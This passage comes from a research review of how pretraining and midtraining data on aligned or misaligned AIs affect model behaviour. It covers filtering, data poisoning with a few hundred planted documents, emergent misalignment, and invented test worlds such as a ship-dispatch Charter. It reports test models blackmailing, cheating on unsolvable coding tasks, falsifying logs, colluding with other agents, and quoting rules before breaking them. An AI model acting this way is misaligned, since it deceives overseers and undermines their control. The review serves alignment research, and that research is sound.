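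The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose. On a test that scores toxicity from 0 to 100, the model trained on clean text scored 41.4 and the one trained with 10 percent 4chan scored 49.5. After DPO the order reversed, with the clean model scoring 38.9 and the 4chan model 27.5. The gap went from 8.1 points to −11.4, a persistence ratio of −1.4, which resembles the pattern that Tice and colleagues found. Supervised fine-tuning produced a much smaller reversal, with scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model. In most tests, the benefit peaked at 10 or 15 percent 4chan and then shrank.

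Li and colleagues explain this by the way a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it represents them as directions that partly overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where v is the unit vector for a concept's direction. If a concept is badly entangled, training that suppresses it also disturbs others. In a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve concepts, they made some concepts rare in the training data and found that these were highly entangled. As the share of data about them grew, the entanglement fell. A model that has read very little toxic text might likewise lack a distinct representation of toxicity for post-training to act on.

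Evidence from the larger models supports this account. Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly but significantly better from the internal activations of the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than from those of the clean model. Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Weak steering reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 36.3 in the clean model and from 49.5 to 16.3 in the model trained on 10 percent 4chan data, with little loss of fluency in either.

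It is less clear that the same thing happened with documents about AI. Preference training can suppress toxicity if people tend to prefer the less toxic answer. But the post-training data Tice and colleagues used contained little about deception or power-seeking, so it is hard to see how post-training could have targeted a clear representation of either. Their misaligned-AI arm also began to improve before post-training, with misaligned choices falling sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. The share of misaligned-AI documents had not changed, and they found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain the drop. Arms that received such documents only late in training also did not end up below the baseline.

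Alternatively, the documents may have taught the model to understand the questions. They describe situations like those in the test and discuss both actions, so a model trained on millions of them may be better at identifying which action developers would want. Post-training would then only need to make it choose that action. Researchers could test this by adding an arm whose documents describe the same situations and options but omit what the AI chose. If that arm improved just as much after post-training, the bad examples would not be the cause. Because Tice and colleagues released their models, researchers can investigate Li and colleagues' explanation without pretraining anything, by checking whether the misaligned-AI arm has a more distinct representation of misaligned behaviour than the unfiltered arm.

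### What the four arms can establish

Each arm was a single training run. Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about 2 points or less for the base models, but these describe variation between the eight question formats and do not measure how much a second run with another seed would differ. They cite research that found training to be fairly stable across seeds. The aligned-AI result has stronger support. Tice and colleagues also trained five other models with aligned-AI documents, varying when the documents appeared and whether the remaining text was filtered. All six models scored below 10 percent on the article questions before post-training and between about 11 and 20 percent afterwards. Some of these models share a pretraining run, so they are not six independent repetitions, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The 6-point rise from misaligned-AI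 documents has weaker support, although adding the documents late produced much larger rises.

Guessing is a more serious problem for the comparison between the unfiltered and filtered arms. With two options, a model that answers at random makes the misaligned choice half the time. So does a model that always picks the first option, once the results are averaged over both orders. The unfiltered arm's rate of 45 percent is close to that, and it also had the strongest tendency to favour one position. Some of its misaligned choices may therefore reflect the position of the answer rather than an expectation about how AIs behave. Suppose that position alone decided 40 percent of its answers. Half of those would be misaligned, contributing 20 points, and the misaligned rate among its other answers would be (44.7 − 20) ÷ 60, or 41 percent. The 40 percent is an invented figure, but any such correction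 would lower the rate. If the filtered arm guessed less, part of the 14-point benefit of filtering would come from that difference in guessing. Guessing cannot produce a rate of 9 percent, so it does not affect the main result for the aligned-AI documents.

However, those documents closely resemble the test. The article questions were the starting point for writing them, and the textbook questions have the same format, the same author and many of the same themes. When Tice and colleagues instead added stories about virtuous AIs in less dramatic settings during midtraining, the results were much worse. They think the original documents may have worked better mainly because they were more similar to the questions. On personality tests, the documents made little difference to traits such as agreeableness and openness, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism.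 The experiment therefore shows that documents about AIs in high-stakes dilemmas change how a model answers questions about such dilemmas, but it is much weaker evidence that they give the model a good character in general.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. Models of this size cannot handle long tasks with tools, where the more worrying incidents with current models have occurred. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option on fewer than 1 percent of the questions when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on 99 percent when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it also means that a capable model could pass the test by recognising what it is supposed to say.

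Tice and colleagues tested in two ways whether the effect persists through further training. In one test, they fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All arms kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training, so ordinary training for other skills did not undo the benefit. In the other, they tried to induce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning each arm on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every arm became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the rest. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the aligned-AI arm recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The study did not include reinforcement learning, whose effect could resemble either result.

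The documents may also have reduced the model's ability. After post-training, the aligned-AI arm averaged 45 percent across seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49 percent for the unfiltered arm. The largest drops, 11 points each, were on science questions and everyday physical reasoning. With one run per arm, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The arms also saw the training data in different orders, which could have contributed.

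### Removing knowledge

The unfiltered arm reused a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier study, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), so only three of the four pretraining runs had to be done. *Deep Ignorance* used nearly the same set-up to study a different question, whether filtering could keep a model from learning hazardous facts about biology, and whether the model would stay ignorant if somebody later tried to teach it those facts.

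The stricter of its two filters removed between 8 and 9 percent of pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on background knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. On the harder form of the test, in which the model could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no apparent loss of other abilities.

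The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could resist. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not very many in absolute terms. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt, so they recommend combining filtering with other protections.

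Two features of the study limit the comparison with Tice and colleagues. Its models never became assistants, so it measured persistence through further training but not ordinary post-training. It also measured models' knowledge rather than their tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this distinction matters a great deal. Removing documents can keep a model from learning a precise technical fact, because relatively few documents contain it. But a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

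### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone could make models more likely to go along with harmful requests. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and scored web documents for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5. They measured how often the models complied after each had received post-training that included safety examples, followed by one round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

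A model trained on the unaltered data complied with 38.8 percent of the harmful requests. Training only on documents with a score of 0 raised the figure to 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues then added new material step by step:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful documents rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
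| Plus conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

The rewritten documents keep the original information but explain what is wrong with it. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was terrible. Most of the benefit came from text that demonstrates refusals or gives moral reasons. Another language model wrote this material and may have passed on some of its own safety training. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the benefit comes from learning about harm in context and how much from imitating a model that already refuses.

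A clear difference between the models appeared only after the mathematics training. Directly after post-training, all the models complied with few harmful requests. After training on the mathematics problems, the compliance rate nearly quadrupled for the model with ordinary pretraining but rose only a little for the safety-pretrained models.

Maini and colleagues also placed a special marker at random points in harmful documents, so that the model would learn to predict the marker when text was becoming harmful. As the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and drops the half most likely to be followed by the marker. With the marker and SafeBeam, compliance fell to about 8 percent. When the marker appeared only in fine-tuning, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence that models retain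 the same behavior longer when they learn it in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, though the pretrained model was also trained on far more examples.

O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues. They found that the variants did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and that some prompting attacks also worked on the variants.

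Sam and colleagues used the same data and model size to test when to introduce the rewritten material, which presents harmful subjects with explanations. Three arms introduced it at the start, after 20 percent of pretraining, or after 60 percent, and trained only on safe text until then. A fourth arm trained on safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, the fourth arm produced the least safe base model, and starting the material after 20 or 60 percent produced the safest. With SafeBeam, starting at once worked best, probably because the model then had all of pretraining to learn what the marker meant.

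Starting earlier also means training on more safety material in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues respond that more material did not always produce a safer model, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. That is a fair argument against the idea that more material is always safer, but too much might do harm, as too little does. A better design would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear. The error bars also seem to reflect repeated sampling of answers from one trained model, so some of the differences between starting points could be chance variation between training runs.

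### How little text can be enough

The aligned-AI arm was trained on more than five billion tokens of synthetic documents. Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in the training data, suggests that far smaller amounts can have lasting effects. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and found that three of the four kinds of unwanted behaviour they studied were still measurable after post-training. For the simplest kind, 0.001 percent was enough.

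The number of altered documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Tice and colleagues raise the open question of whether the effects of ordinary documents follow the same rule. If they do, groups that can afford only small models could use them to learn how many documents a large model would need. There is reason to doubt it, because poisoning usually plants one narrow response to an unusual input, which nothing else in the training data competes with, while a general tendency has to compete with all the other training text about how AIs behave.

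Poisoning also shows the limits of filtering, since a filter that removes 99 percent of the relevant documents may still leave enough to plant a narrow behaviour. An incomplete filter can work better against hazardous knowledge, because the few documents that remain seldom contain everything a model would need to be useful.

### Removing bad text or adding good text

Removing documents has worked better than adding them when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false information about the hazardous subjects, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that even false documents made the models more familiar with the subjects.

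Adding good examples has improved behaviour more than filtering has. In Tice and colleagues' study, the aligned-AI documents reduced misaligned choices by more than twice as much as filtering did. Filtering may have helped there because it removed descriptions of the character that the test asked the model to play. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, filtering alone made behaviour worse, while the added material improved it. The comparison is not entirely even, because in both studies the added text dealt directly with the kind of situation in the test, whereas the filters removed whole categories of text, including useful documents.

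A third aim is to make a model easy to correct later. The 4chan experiment and the SafeBeam results both suggest that including some harmful text in the pretraining data can help, because a model that has seen such text and can tell it apart from other text is easier to steer away from it. But the base model in the 4chan experiment became more toxic, so this approach makes sense only for developers who control everything that happens to the model after pretraining. It suits open-weight models poorly, since anyone who downloads one can leave out the correction.

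Filtering the text and adding documents about aligned AI improved behaviour only a little more than adding the documents alone. Before post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues trained with both changes made misaligned choices on 4.2 percent of the article questions, compared with 9.2 percent for the model trained with the documents but no filter. After post-training, under the matched prompt, the rates were 10.6 and 12.4 percent. A group that wants to change a model's behaviour and can afford to train only one model on altered data would therefore do better to add documents than to build a filter. Adding documents also does not require pretraining a model from scratch.

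## Experiments that alter only the last stage of base-model training

A group that cannot afford pretraining can download a base model, midtrain it on synthetic documents, and then post-train every arm of the experiment in the same way. Most groups mix the synthetic documents with about the same amount of replay, which is ordinary text like that in the model's earlier training, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned. A careful design includes a control arm that trains on the same number of tokens about an unrelated topic.

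Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100-hours to train on 550 billion tokens, so training the same model on another billion would take about 36 H100-hours (20,000 ÷ 550). Their supervised fine-tuning, at about 4 billion tokens, would take more compute than that. But the shorter experiment can replace the full one only if the two produce similar results.

### Documents throughout training or only at the end

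Tice and colleagues checked this with their documents about well-behaved AIs. They trained one model on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining, and a second on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. A third model completed both stages on ordinary text and then trained on a final billion tokens, half documents and half replay. After identical post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action on 13.2 percent of the article questions and the third on 15.2 percent. (The earlier table gives 12.4 percent for the first model, presumably because of a different system prompt.) This two-point difference is small compared with the gap of more than 20 points between the first model and one trained on no such documents.

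Before post-training, the late documents had an even larger effect than the ones spread throughout training. They also seemed to harm ability slightly less. The two late arms averaged 47 percent on the seven standard benchmarks, two points above the early arm. But that difference could be chance, and the late arms did worst on a broad test of knowledge.

The arms differed in quantity as well as timing, since the early arm used about ten times as many documents. Late documents may have more effect per token, or 500 million tokens may already be enough for the full effect. An arm with 500 million tokens spread across all of pretraining would distinguish between these explanations, but it would need a full pretraining run.

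One objection to alignment pretraining is that the content of the documents matters and their timing does not. Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) seem to take this view in the title of *Constitutional Midtraining: Content Presence Drives Alignment Gains*. If they are right, the results of Tice and colleagues do not depend on using the documents in pretraining, and midtraining is the better design because it measures the same effect for far less money.

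The objection fits the result for aligned-AI documents well, but not the result for misaligned-AI documents. When Tice and colleagues spread the misaligned-AI documents throughout training, the post-trained model behaved better than the unfiltered one, but when they added the documents late, misconduct rose and stayed higher after post-training. The quantities of documents differed here too, so timing may not be the cause, but the presence of the documents alone cannot explain effects in opposite directions. The comparison by Minder and colleagues also found that early and late exposure affected a model's values differently. Midtraining therefore looks like a good substitute for adding documents throughout training with one kind of document and one kind of test, and each new use of it needs its own justification.

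### OpenAI's test on a larger model

The models that Tice and colleagues trained were small, and none went through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test on a larger model that did go through reinforcement learning, and that no outside group could have trained. The researchers trained a base model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about 340 million tokens, with no replay. One arm was trained on documents in which the AI behaves well, another on documents in which it behaves badly, and a third skipped this stage.

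All three arms then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on aligned-AI documents behaved best and the one trained on misaligned-AI documents behaved worst, as expected. All three models behaved much better than those in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps narrowed further on the textbook questions, which are less like the training documents.

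OpenAI also ran seven tests in a chat setting, including tests of compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and a blackmail scenario. On five of the seven, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. The aligned-AI documents gave the better result on blackmail, while the misaligned-AI documents did so on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model trained without the documents.

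In the agentic tests, where a model takes actions instead of only answering, the average scores did not differ significantly. Some of these tests measure secret rule-breaking. Others use coding problems that cannot be solved honestly, so any model that passes must have cheated. The model trained on aligned-AI documents was the best of the three at avoiding collusion with another agent and avoiding falsifying logs, but the worst on a task about verifying long documents.

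OpenAI presents these as early negative results. The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them, and outside the original questions the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. The team that made the documents read the same results more favourably. On questions close to the documents, a difference remained after heavy reinforcement learning. Behaviour also improved in chat and in some of the agentic tests that the documents targeted most clearly. The team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might achieve more. It accepted that using descriptions of good conduct to produce good conduct in agentic tasks is harder.

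Both readings agree that stories about bad AIs mostly helped as much as stories about good ones, which is the most awkward finding. Their explanations are also similar. Training on any text about alignment may make the concept more prominent in the model, and OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning can then build on it more easily. If so, the improvement in chat is not evidence for Tice and colleagues' original hypothesis, that models come to behave like the AIs they read about. This explanation still lacks a control, because the third arm had no extra documents. Adding an arm with 340 million tokens on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would test whether the subject mattered.

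### The ship-dispatch experiments

OpenAI tested whether the effect of training on documents extends to new situations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines et al., September 2026) also tested how easily later training can undo that effect. Its main models were Google's Gemma 3, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion, each midtrained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, half of them replay.

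The experiments take place in an invented port, where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow the Charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and which come first, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The Charter never mentions cost. In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Only a crew called Kest has enough skill. Kest also makes the lowest offer, 405 coins, made up of a 40-coin fee, 20 coins per sailor per day and a 65-coin supplement. The next cheapest crew asks 510. Kest is the right choice under both motives, so the example doesn't indicate which one the model should adopt.

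Baines and colleagues midtrained one copy of each model on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy on ordinary text. They taught all the copies to follow instructions and then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments like the one above. In a second version of the fine-tuning, 164 of the examples (2 percent) were voyages where the two motives conflict, and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. In a third version, the clerk followed the Charter in those examples. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter in test voyages where doing so cost more.

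| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Ordinary text (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

Without conflicting examples, the documents almost completely determined the model's behaviour. Just 164 examples of profit-seeking reduced Charter-following from 90 to 13 percent. Much more midtraining hardly helped, and Charter-following still fell to 17 percent in a model midtrained on a billion tokens.

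This is a serious weakness, though less serious than 164 out of 8,192 suggests. The other 8,028 fine-tuning examples fit both motives, so only the 164 showed which motive to follow, and they had the same form as the test. The control also fell, from 37 to 5 percent, and the gap between the Charter model and the control shrank from 53 points to 8, or 15 percent of its original size. Log-odds give a fairer comparison because both rates are now near the floor, and on that measure about 38 percent of the difference remained. The Charter model still followed the rules more than twice as often as the control.

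Baines and colleagues questioned both the model that followed the Charter 90 percent of the time and the one that followed it 13 percent of the time. The two models knew the rules equally well, recited them equally readily and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit. A group that tests a midtrained model only by asking about its values could therefore miss a large change in its behavior.

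Model size also mattered. Training on charter documents raised rule-following from 22 to 65 percent in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and from 43 to 75 percent in the 27-billion-parameter one. It had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter version at any amount up to 50 million tokens. A university group that tested only the smallest model would have concluded that midtraining does not work.

#### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

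Developers hope that midtraining will cover situations that post-training leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that clearly followed the Charter, but whose outcomes depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The midtraining documents had covered all seven. Every model, including the control, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. Midtraining on the Charter documents raised rule-following on the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

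That is a real improvement, but it is far from reliable, and part of it came from worked examples in the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank. In another experiment, they removed the worked examples of every rule from the 12-billion-parameter model's documents, leaving only descriptions of good behaviour. After fine-tuning on assignments that fitted both motives, the model followed the Charter 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent with worked examples and 22 percent with no Charter documents.

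A second invented setting gave a similar result. Baines and colleagues made up a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and logical operators such as AND are in capitals. They midtrained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of its eight tested rules. Use of the other four rules fell as fine-tuning went on. In GLM-4.5-Air with the most midtraining, it fell from 75 percent before fine-tuning to 68 percent after 256 examples and 50 percent after 1,024. The control almost never used those rules, so the documents still had a large effect, but fine-tuning weakened it even though the programs never contradicted the documents.

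The drop under reinforcement learning, described earlier in this report, is harder to interpret. For that experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 and added the resulting weight changes to Google's finished assistant. This shortcut could save outside groups the cost of post-training. However, the Charter model received 190 million tokens and the control only 50 million, so the arms did not match. When the Charter model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway, so it still had the information but no longer acted on it.

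Most of these results come from one training run each, in a setting much simpler than a real assistant's work. Baines and colleagues copied public methods, and they expect leading companies to have better ones. Their experiments show that midtraining can fail under fairly ordinary conditions, but not how often it fails in practice.

### Teaching a model its principles

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to make midtraining and fine-tuning work together. A model first reads documents that explain a set of principles, then trains on examples of an assistant following them. The documents should lead the model to learn the principle behind the examples instead of a surface habit. In their simplest demonstration, the fine-tuning examples express only a liking for cream cheese, which the documents explain either by its affordability or by affection for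 America. The researchers then test whether the model favours affordable or American things in general.

Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models. They argue that the method works as intended only if the two stages achieve more together than their separate effects add up to. If T is the strength of the trait, this means

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0.

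Of the twelve tests, covering two traits in each of six models, six gave clearly positive results, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cream-cheese fine-tuning than with it. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from models absorbing opinions directly from the documents rather than from a change in how they interpret the fine-tuning examples.

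The method did better on a more serious problem, harmful conduct by AI agents. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 67 percent of test scenarios. In Baines and colleagues' reproduction, fine-tuning on examples of good conduct lowered this to 44 percent, and training on the documents before the same fine-tuning lowered it to 6 percent. They then reversed 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples so that the assistant acted against its principles. Misconduct rose to 65 percent without the documents and 31 percent with them. With 20 percent reversed, the model trained on the documents returned to 67 percent. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, did not return to its starting rate until 80 percent of the examples were reversed.

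The 2 percent result is in one way more worrying than the dispatch result, because the other 98 percent of the examples supported the principles instead of being neutral. But the documents helped at every level of contamination, so a few bad examples were not enough to remove their effect.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested two models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released, one trained on the documents and fine-tuned, the other only fine-tuned. They trained both further on harmless, unrelated instructions. At the worst point, the model without documents had lost 88 percent of its improvement in behaviour, while the model with documents had lost 39 percent. The difference is large, though it comes from a single run. A university group could repeat the experiment cheaply because both starting models are public.

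In the same study, fine-tuning on answers written by Claude made the Qwen model worse at graduate-level science questions, and mixing in answers that Qwen had written itself recovered most of the loss. Nearly all synthetic documents for midtraining also come from a model other than the one being trained, and they may do similar damage. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test this, so experimenters should measure ability as well as behaviour in every arm.

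Kutasov and colleagues applied the general approach to Claude. They trained a base model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate in their test scenario fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model also learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as questions and answers.

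This learning seems to have been incomplete, because the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The comparison model had also skipped the document stage, so, as in OpenAI's study, it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the documents' content. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic has not described the experiment in enough detail to repeat it.

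### When ordinary fine-tuning removes the effect

A small study of compassion for animals, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), found much less persistence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose this value because ordinary safety training rarely deals with it, which makes the effect of added data easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test about animals' interests, the copy trained on documents scored 77 percent and the other scored 40 percent.

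After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training, the scores were 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000 both were about 52 percent. Most of the documents' effect disappeared in the first 2,500 examples, and the rest was gone by 5,000. The starting comparison was also uneven, because the documents supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only about 0.2 million.

This seems to contradict the results of Tice and colleagues, whose effects persisted through training on more than two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may be responsible, since their model was already an assistant when it was trained on the documents, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. That may be part of the explanation, but in a separate experiment Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base version of Llama, and ordinary fine-tuning again greatly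 reduced compassion. The amount of data may also matter, since even the late arms of Tice and colleagues were trained on about a hundred times as many tokens of documents. Unlike Tice and colleagues, Brazilek and Tidmarsh adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have produced a shallower change.

Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this part of the effect remained after instruction training. The urban-density models are the kind of control that the OpenAI and Anthropic studies lacked, and adding them cost very little at this scale.

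### Geodesic's move to larger models

Geodesic Research, the non-profit in Cambridge, England, that produced *Alignment Pretraining*, has since decided to move away from full pretraining runs. It gives three reasons: midtraining had worked well enough in its own comparison, midtraining lets it use much larger and more capable models, and researchers at AI companies told it that a midtraining method is easier for them to adopt. Geodesic now works mostly with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini.

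*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first large study with this model. It addresses the problem that training data can teach a model a bad habit along with a useful skill, when developers want it to keep only the skill. In an existing method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it is supposed to behave badly. The model then associates the bad habit with that instruction and shows it less often when the instruction is absent.

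O'Brien and colleagues tried to use midtraining to confine a model's misbehavior to a "quarantine" mode. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary to mark this mode, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in quarantine mode but behave well everywhere else, along with 300 million tokens of replay. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt that put it in quarantine mode. Some versions of the advice were in German or Shakespearean English, to test whether a harmless trait would carry over outside quarantine mode when the harmful one did not.

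Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. The German and the Shakespearean style carried over. But inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. Midtraining did better in one reinforcement-learning experiment, where the model with the most varied documents stayed well behaved in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

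O'Brien and colleagues also tested how much the content of the documents mattered. In some control arms, the documents described a quarantine mode that only made the AI bring every conversation round to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. In another, the mode changed nothing. The control documents still lowered misalignment by an average of 13 points on the broader tests, about two-thirds of the reduction from documents about unsafe behaviour, but they achieved less than a third of the reduction on risky advice. Without these controls, the whole reduction would have looked like an effect of training on documents about unsafe AIs.

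The method was also fragile. Results improved up to 300 million tokens of documents and then got worse, and the rate of risky advice was back at 38 percent after 1.8 billion tokens. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Putting the ordinary word "quarantine" in the prompt, without the special token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21 to 51 percent.

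Work at this size takes little computation but many GPUs. Nemotron 3 Super uses only about 12 billion of its parameters for any one token, so training on 600 million tokens takes about 6 × 12 billion × 600 million = 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a five-hundredth of one of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs. However, a standard training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each of the model's 120 billion parameters, or nearly 2 terabytes in total. That would fill 24 H100s before the run began, while the typical academic has four GPUs. Geodesic can do it because it has access to Isambard-AI. Most university groups would have to use a smaller model or train only a small set of added weights.

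### What a late start cannot test

Continued training cannot remove anything from the data a model has already been trained on, so no midtraining experiment could have produced the models trained on filtered data by Tice and colleagues or those in *Deep Ignorance*. A midtraining study can show that adding stories about well-behaved AI reduces misconduct, or that adding more stories about rogue AI increases it, but not how a model would behave if it had never been trained on stories about rogue AI.

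Late-training experiments also cannot show how training on material affects a model while its basic concepts are still forming. Li, Chen and colleagues' explanation of the 4chan result concerns this early period, so adding the same text to a finished base model might not have the same effect. In Tice and colleagues' base models, documents added late changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout training did, so a midtraining study could also exaggerate the importance of material that is normally scattered across a web crawl.

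The third problem is text that the base model has already been trained on. Google and Meta have not published the pretraining data for Gemma and Llama, so outsiders can't tell how much of it already discusses AI alignment. If a great deal does, adding more may have little effect, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that such documents don't matter. This might be one reason the six models in the cream-cheese experiment reacted so differently. Mistral Nemo showed the strongest combined effect for affordability and none for America, while Llama showed the reverse.

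Invented subjects avoid part of this problem, since no base model's training data covered the Charter, Python 4 or the quarantine token. But they do not remove a model's existing leanings. GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew more often than the one the Charter required, even without training on documents about the port. For questions about real subjects, a fully open model such as Olmo 3 is a better starting point, because researchers can search its training data for similar documents before they add their own.

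## Small models and artificial training worlds

Midtraining starts from a base model that somebody else trained, often on unpublished text. Researchers who want to know everything a model learned from can instead write a program that generates all of the model's training data as artificial sequences following rules they chose. They can also change the mixture of data however they like.

Models that learn from such data can be very small and take little compute to train. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 small design on about 246 million tokens. For roughly 100 million parameters, the formula C = 6ND gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, around 1/150,000 of one of Tice and colleagues' runs. An H100 working as efficiently as theirs did would need about eight minutes. Small models use a GPU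 less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed, a student could train two arms with five seeds each on one GPU in about 13 hours.

### An invented world with two kinds of answer

Askin and colleagues built their main artificial world from 64 hidden "steps". A step is like an idea in ordinary language, such as a symptom in a medical question. The model sees each step only as a string of two to five tokens, produced by that step's own small grammar. Each grammar can produce several strings, much as people can word one idea in different ways.

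A domain stands in for a subject such as medicine or finance. It consists of 16 steps and the probabilities of moving from one to another, and a random walk of three to six steps through it forms the prompt. A task is the rule for turning the walk into an answer, and stands in for a kind of request, such as advice or a summary. Every task has two coherent answers. In the easiest task, these are the last and first steps of the walk, so if the walk visits steps 4, 25 and 46, the answers are 46 and 4. Askin and colleagues call the kind of answer that the alignment stage teaches "aligned" and the other kind "misaligned", though neither is harmful.

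The model is first pretrained on twelve tasks in eight domains, normally with equal numbers of aligned and misaligned answers. It then goes through an alignment stage, which is 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on aligned answers in every combination of task and domain. Finally, it is trained on 128 examples of the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. Emergent misalignment in this world means that misaligned answers also become more common in other combinations.

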